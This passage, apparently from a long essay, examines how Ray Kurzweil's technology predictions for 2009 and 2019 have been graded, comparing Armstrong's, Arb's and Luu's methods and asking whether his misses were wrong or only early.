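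A regrading could settle some of this. One group could judge all 277 statements in mixed order, with the same country in mind and the same rule for ambiguous words. Comparing each grader's 2009 score with their own 2019 score would remove much of the effect of some graders being stricter than others. To measure lateness, graders would judge each statement twice, once for the year in the chapter's title and once for two years later. For the 2019 chapter, the later date would be 2021, when the pandemic had made remote teaching common, so the few statements about remote teaching would need separate treatment. Graders would also have to look up what 2009 was like, since few people remember details such as how many printers were wireless.

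Even then, the two sets would contain different predictions. Isolating the effect of the horizon would require pairs of similar claims, and differences in wording can make even those hard to compare. For example, Kurzweil described the human underclass in 2009 as stable in size, which Armstrong judged false. For 2019 he wrote only that the underclass would still be an issue, and that prediction received the best average grade on the list.

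## What the grading can say about technology forecasts

In his 2020 write-up, Armstrong thanked Kurzweil for having the courage to write down and date his predictions, and said he strongly suspected that most people's 1999 predictions about 2019 would have been much worse. He may be right, but his data can't test this because nobody else's 1999 predictions were graded the same way. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether 24% of grades on the true side is good or bad.

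Without one, a raw score can mislead. Someone in 1999 who simply negated every prediction in Kurzweil's chapter would have scored about 66% while knowing nothing about technology, because the 2020 graders placed about that share of their grades on the false side. Luu illustrates how safe it is to deny bold claims with the economist Bryan Caplan, who reports winning all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against other people's rash opinions. But someone using this method never predicts a big change until it is already very likely.

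The rules in *Assessing Kurzweil’s 1999 predictions for 2019* excluded weighting for difficulty, so a bold prediction that came true earned no more credit than a safe, correct prediction that something would not happen.

Kurzweil also gave no probabilities. Forecasts with probabilities can be graded by the Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. Suppose a quarter of a forecaster's predictions come true. If the forecaster gave every prediction a 30% probability, the score is 0.25 × 0.7² + 0.75 × 0.3², or 0.19, which is respectable. At 90%, the score is 0.61, which is terrible. Kurzweil wrote his predictions in the present tense, which suggests confidence near 90%, but that may only be his style.

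Forecasters can also be precise about dates without stating probabilities. In *Predictions Scorecard*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks grades forecasts he published on 1 January 2018. He gave each one a "no earlier than" date, a "by" date, or both, or marked it "not in my lifetime", meaning after 2049. If a forecast with both dates is wrong, anyone can see whether it was too early or too late.

### Controls that readers proposed

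In 2012 a reader of Armstrong's first, ten-paragraph grading suggested two controls. One was blind grading. The other was to write a reversed copy of each prediction, so that "technology X will be ubiquitous" becomes "technology X will not be ubiquitous", and show each grader only one of the two versions.

If graders judged only the facts, the share who accept a statement and the share who accept its opposite could not add up to more than 100%. If 40% accept the original and 75% accept the reversed version, the total is 115%, so some graders must be agreeing with whatever they read. The reader expected a total above 100% because experiments with horoscopes and psychic readings had shown similar effects. The total might well have been below 100% among the 2020 graders, since a strict grader can reject both a vague sentence and its opposite. Either result would be evidence about the graders'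 habits, but not about whether Kurzweil forecasts better than other people.

Comparing Kurzweil with other forecasters requires someone else's list of predictions. One reader pointed to the cartoonist Scott Adams, who had assessed the predictions in his own novel from about ten years earlier. Of the two quoted in the discussion, one was true (data mining would predict individual behaviour very accurately) and one was false (terrorists would regularly bomb American targets with small drones). Two predictions are too few for a comparison. Another reader suggested a tougher standard, the internal product discussions at companies such as Microsoft and Apple. Kurzweil was forecasting his own industry, where products often take more than four years to develop, so an insider already knows a good deal about the next ten years.

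The choice of forecasters to compare Kurzweil with can also decide the result. In *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see*, a forum discussion about a later grading project, one commenter said they could nominate the AI critic Gary Marcus, but only because they expected his record to look bad. A fair comparison group has to be chosen before anyone knows how its members will score.

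### Three science-fiction writers

*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, by Holden Karnofsky, describes an attempt to do this. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. Sceptics asked how well past thinkers had predicted the future, and he commissioned Arb Research, a small consultancy, to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He picked them because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction.

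Arb searched 475 files of the three men's nonfiction, about a third of what they had written. It marked each prediction right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss", and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to base it on). Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb generally assumed the average horizon of the author's dated ones. Karnofsky counted only predictions made for at least 30 years ahead. The last column below is a stricter calculation from his counts, with every "ambiguous or near miss" treated as wrong.

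| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, as a share of right and wrong | Right, as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Heinlein's overall score is not far behind Clarke's and Asimov's, but he did much worse on difficult predictions. Among predictions rated 4 or 5 for difficulty, and leaving out the middle category, Clarke got 14 of 24 right, Asimov 10 of 21, and Heinlein 1 of 17. Nearly all of Heinlein's successes were easy predictions, such as that there would be no time travel. Asimov's successes include a 1964 prediction that people would use the screen of a phone to study documents and read passages from books. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concluded that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

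Many of the verdicts are debatable. Heinlein had predicted that a continent-wide radar net run by an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, and Arb marked this right. A reader objected that autopilots are not central control, and Arb's data collector agreed to change the grade to ambiguous. Arb paid for such corrections, so its current figures may differ slightly from those in the table. For *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model extract and grade the predictions in one Asimov article. The model found ten of the 14 predictions Arb had extracted and gave seven of those ten the same grade. Spicer considers Brier scores inappropriate for texts like these but finds subjective grades informative. If models can do this work cheaply, a much larger comparison group becomes affordable.

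Applying Karnofsky's formula to Armstrong's pooled shares gives Kurzweil 48% for 2009 (from the direct volunteers) and 27% for 2019. His 2009 score is level with Clarke's, and his 2019 score is a little below Heinlein's. The comparison is rough. Kurzweil was looking 10 or 20 years ahead instead of 30 or more, which should have made his task easier, but his predictions were graded against a particular year, while most of the writers' predictions had no date. Armstrong's graders could also choose Weakly True for claims that Arb might have called near misses. One reader also suspected that writers whose imagined futures proved wrong would never have become the Big Three.

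### "Mediocre" to "fine", or 7%

Karnofsky rated Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine", too aggressive overall but with some notable successes. He relied on the pooled grades from both of Armstrong's exercises, and Luu rejects that use of them. Karnofsky also saw a pattern across studies of interesting predictions about the distant future coming true 40 to 50% of the time. One of his examples is *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. A 2002 paper judged about 45% of the book's forecasts accurate.

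Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague of Karnofsky's, called Kahn and Wiener grossly overconfident because he read them as being 90 to 95% sure. Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were overconfident but treats this as separate from whether they had any foresight. Someone deciding what to prepare for can learn a lot from a forecaster who is right about half the time on hard questions, even one who sounds far too certain. This seems to be the best argument for Karnofsky's view, but he concedes that there is no clear benchmark for a "fine" track record and that he is making a judgement call.

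Luu graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions for dates from 1985 to 2019 and found 4 of 59 correct, or 7%. Including a few arguable cases makes it 7 of 62, or 11%. The list was the version of a Wikipedia list that a business associate of Kurzweil's had cited to support the 86% figure. Luu also graded two other futurists. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on the first part of a 1997 book, and Patrick Dixon, who advises businesses on trends, scored 10% on a 1998 book. These are the closest thing to rival lists from the same years, and Kurzweil did about as well as the other two. That doesn't confirm Armstrong's suspicion about "most people", who are not professional futurists, but it gives no reason to think Kurzweil was unusually bad.

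The predictions Luu marked correct were mostly dull, such as that no global economic collapse would occur. This is Luu's main argument against leniency. People often excuse Kurzweil's low score by saying that he made bold predictions, but that excuse is weak if the bold ones are those that failed.

However, Luu's own grading is not entirely consistent. Kurzweil predicted that computers would make their own art and music in every field. Luu said this was arguably true as written but marked it wrong because it was not close in spirit. Luu also left a few predictions unchecked, reasoning that Kurzweil's accuracy was so low that they wouldn't matter.

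One example of the disagreement is Kurzweil's prediction that by 2019 massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms (programs that improve solutions by imitating natural selection) would be in wide use. Luu marked it wrong because the "and" requires both parts to be true, so the part about neural nets earned no credit. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* granted that Kurzweil was wrong about genetic algorithms, but thought that people in 1999 would have dismissed the whole claim. Judged by how unlikely it seemed in 1999, the part about neural nets is one of the most impressive predictions in the chapter.

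Near misses explain only part of the gap between the two sides. Even if every item in Arb's middle category counts as wrong, the three writers still score between 28% and 40%, which Luu acknowledges is well ahead of the futurists. The other main dispute is over vague claims. Arb marked as right a passage that only asked a series of questions about computers in professional sport, and another saying that something "may well" happen. Luu would not grade either one, because nothing could have made them false. Luu is right, since a claim that cannot fail is not evidence of foresight. But finding out how far the writers' scores would fall without such claims would require going through the whole data set again.

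### Wrong, or only early?

Some of the technologies that Kurzweil wrongly predicted for 2019 may still arrive later. *Futurism's Track Record* reports an impression, from many old predictions, that futurists judge what is technically feasible far better than the elite opinion of their time. But they are often too optimistic about when it will arrive and have little ability to foresee which feasible products will sell.

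Readers of the 2020 results discussed two ways Kurzweil could be systematically early. He might be ten years ahead, in which case most of his predictions for 2019 will be true by 2029. Or he might expect everything to happen twice as fast as it does, in which case the progress he expected in the 20 years from 1999 to 2019 will take 40, and most of the predictions will be true by 2039. One commenter gave the first hypothesis a probability of about 15% and the second about 25%, which leaves about 60% for neither.

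Several people had heard that Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were mostly true by 2019. Even if that is correct, it doesn't show whether his predictions come true ten years late or take twice as long as he expected, because both hypotheses give 2019 for a prediction made in 1999 about 2009. For his 2019 predictions, the first hypothesis gives 2029 and the second gives 2039, so Armstrong suggested revisiting them in both years. Those results can be compared claim by claim with *Kurzweil's predictions' individual scores*, where Armstrong published the mean and spread of the grades for every statement.

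Armstrong doubted that any single rule would fit all the predictions, and expected some to be right, some premature and some wrong. Kurzweil's prediction about life expectancy supports this view. He predicted that it would be over one hundred by 2019, but *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) gives the American figure as 78.9 years. According to Luu, life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years per year when Kurzweil was writing. At that rate it would take another century to reach one hundred, so reaching it by 2029 or even 2039 is implausible without a medical breakthrough.

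Kurzweil has also pushed back his date for radical life extension. In 2001 he expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. By 2016 he gave the date as 2029. The predicted wait had grown from ten years to thirteen, but it would have shrunk if his original forecast had been only ten years too early.

For computer hardware, a shortfall can be converted into a delay. *How Futurists Got The Future All Wrong*, an informal blog review, compares the 20 million billion calculations a second that Kurzweil expected from a $4,000 device with hardware that performs 27.2 trillion. The gap is a factor of about 700, or nine to ten doublings. Closing it would take roughly ten years if speed per dollar doubles every year, and nineteen if it doubles every two years. Luu considers the comparison meaningless unless one specifies the kind of calculation.

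A better score in 2029 would not by itself vindicate Kurzweil. Armstrong noted that most of the statements seem to be "once true, always true". For example, once translation software is good enough for everyday conversation, it is unlikely to get worse. Someone who listed a hundred plausible inventions and gave them random dates would therefore also score better every decade. To credit Kurzweil with good foresight but poor timing, one would have to show that his predictions came true around the time one of the two hypotheses specifies, or sooner than those on other people's lists. The few statements that something has not happened yet can only become false over time.

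### Four of the claims in 2026

A few examples show how differently the statements have aged. They are an illustration, not a new grading.

Fully convincing virtual touch (statement 59), one of the five unanimous failures, is still not available. People can buy gloves and vests that vibrate or press on the skin, but these don't come close to simulating touch over the whole body.

Kurzweil also wrote that three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes would be a prevalent form of computing circuitry. Not all of the 2020 graders rejected this prediction, but commercial processors in 2026 are still made of silicon.

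Spoken dialogue has changed much more. Kurzweil expected people to communicate with computers by speech and gesture instead of keyboards, and Luu marked this wrong in 2022 because keyboards had not gone away. Ordinary users can now hold long spoken conversations with AI systems, so Kurzweil was right that the technology would come, but it still hasn't replaced keyboards.

He also predicted that people would be beginning to form relationships with automated personalities. In 2019, *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* cited, as the closest example, video-game characters that let the player choose one of five replies. By 2026 many people use chatbots as companions, and because Kurzweil wrote only that such relationships were "beginning", the claim is now easy to accept as true. The two claims that depended on new hardware are hardly closer to being true than they were in 2019, while the two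 that depended mainly on software are much closer, so a single delay does not fit the whole chapter.

Kurzweil has not adopted either kind of delay. In a 2024 book he repeated his older forecasts that AI will reach human intelligence by 2029 and that people will merge with machines by 2045. Adding ten years to 2029 would give 2039, and doubling the time from 1999 would give 2059. Given what AI systems could do by late 2026, 2059 looks much too late.
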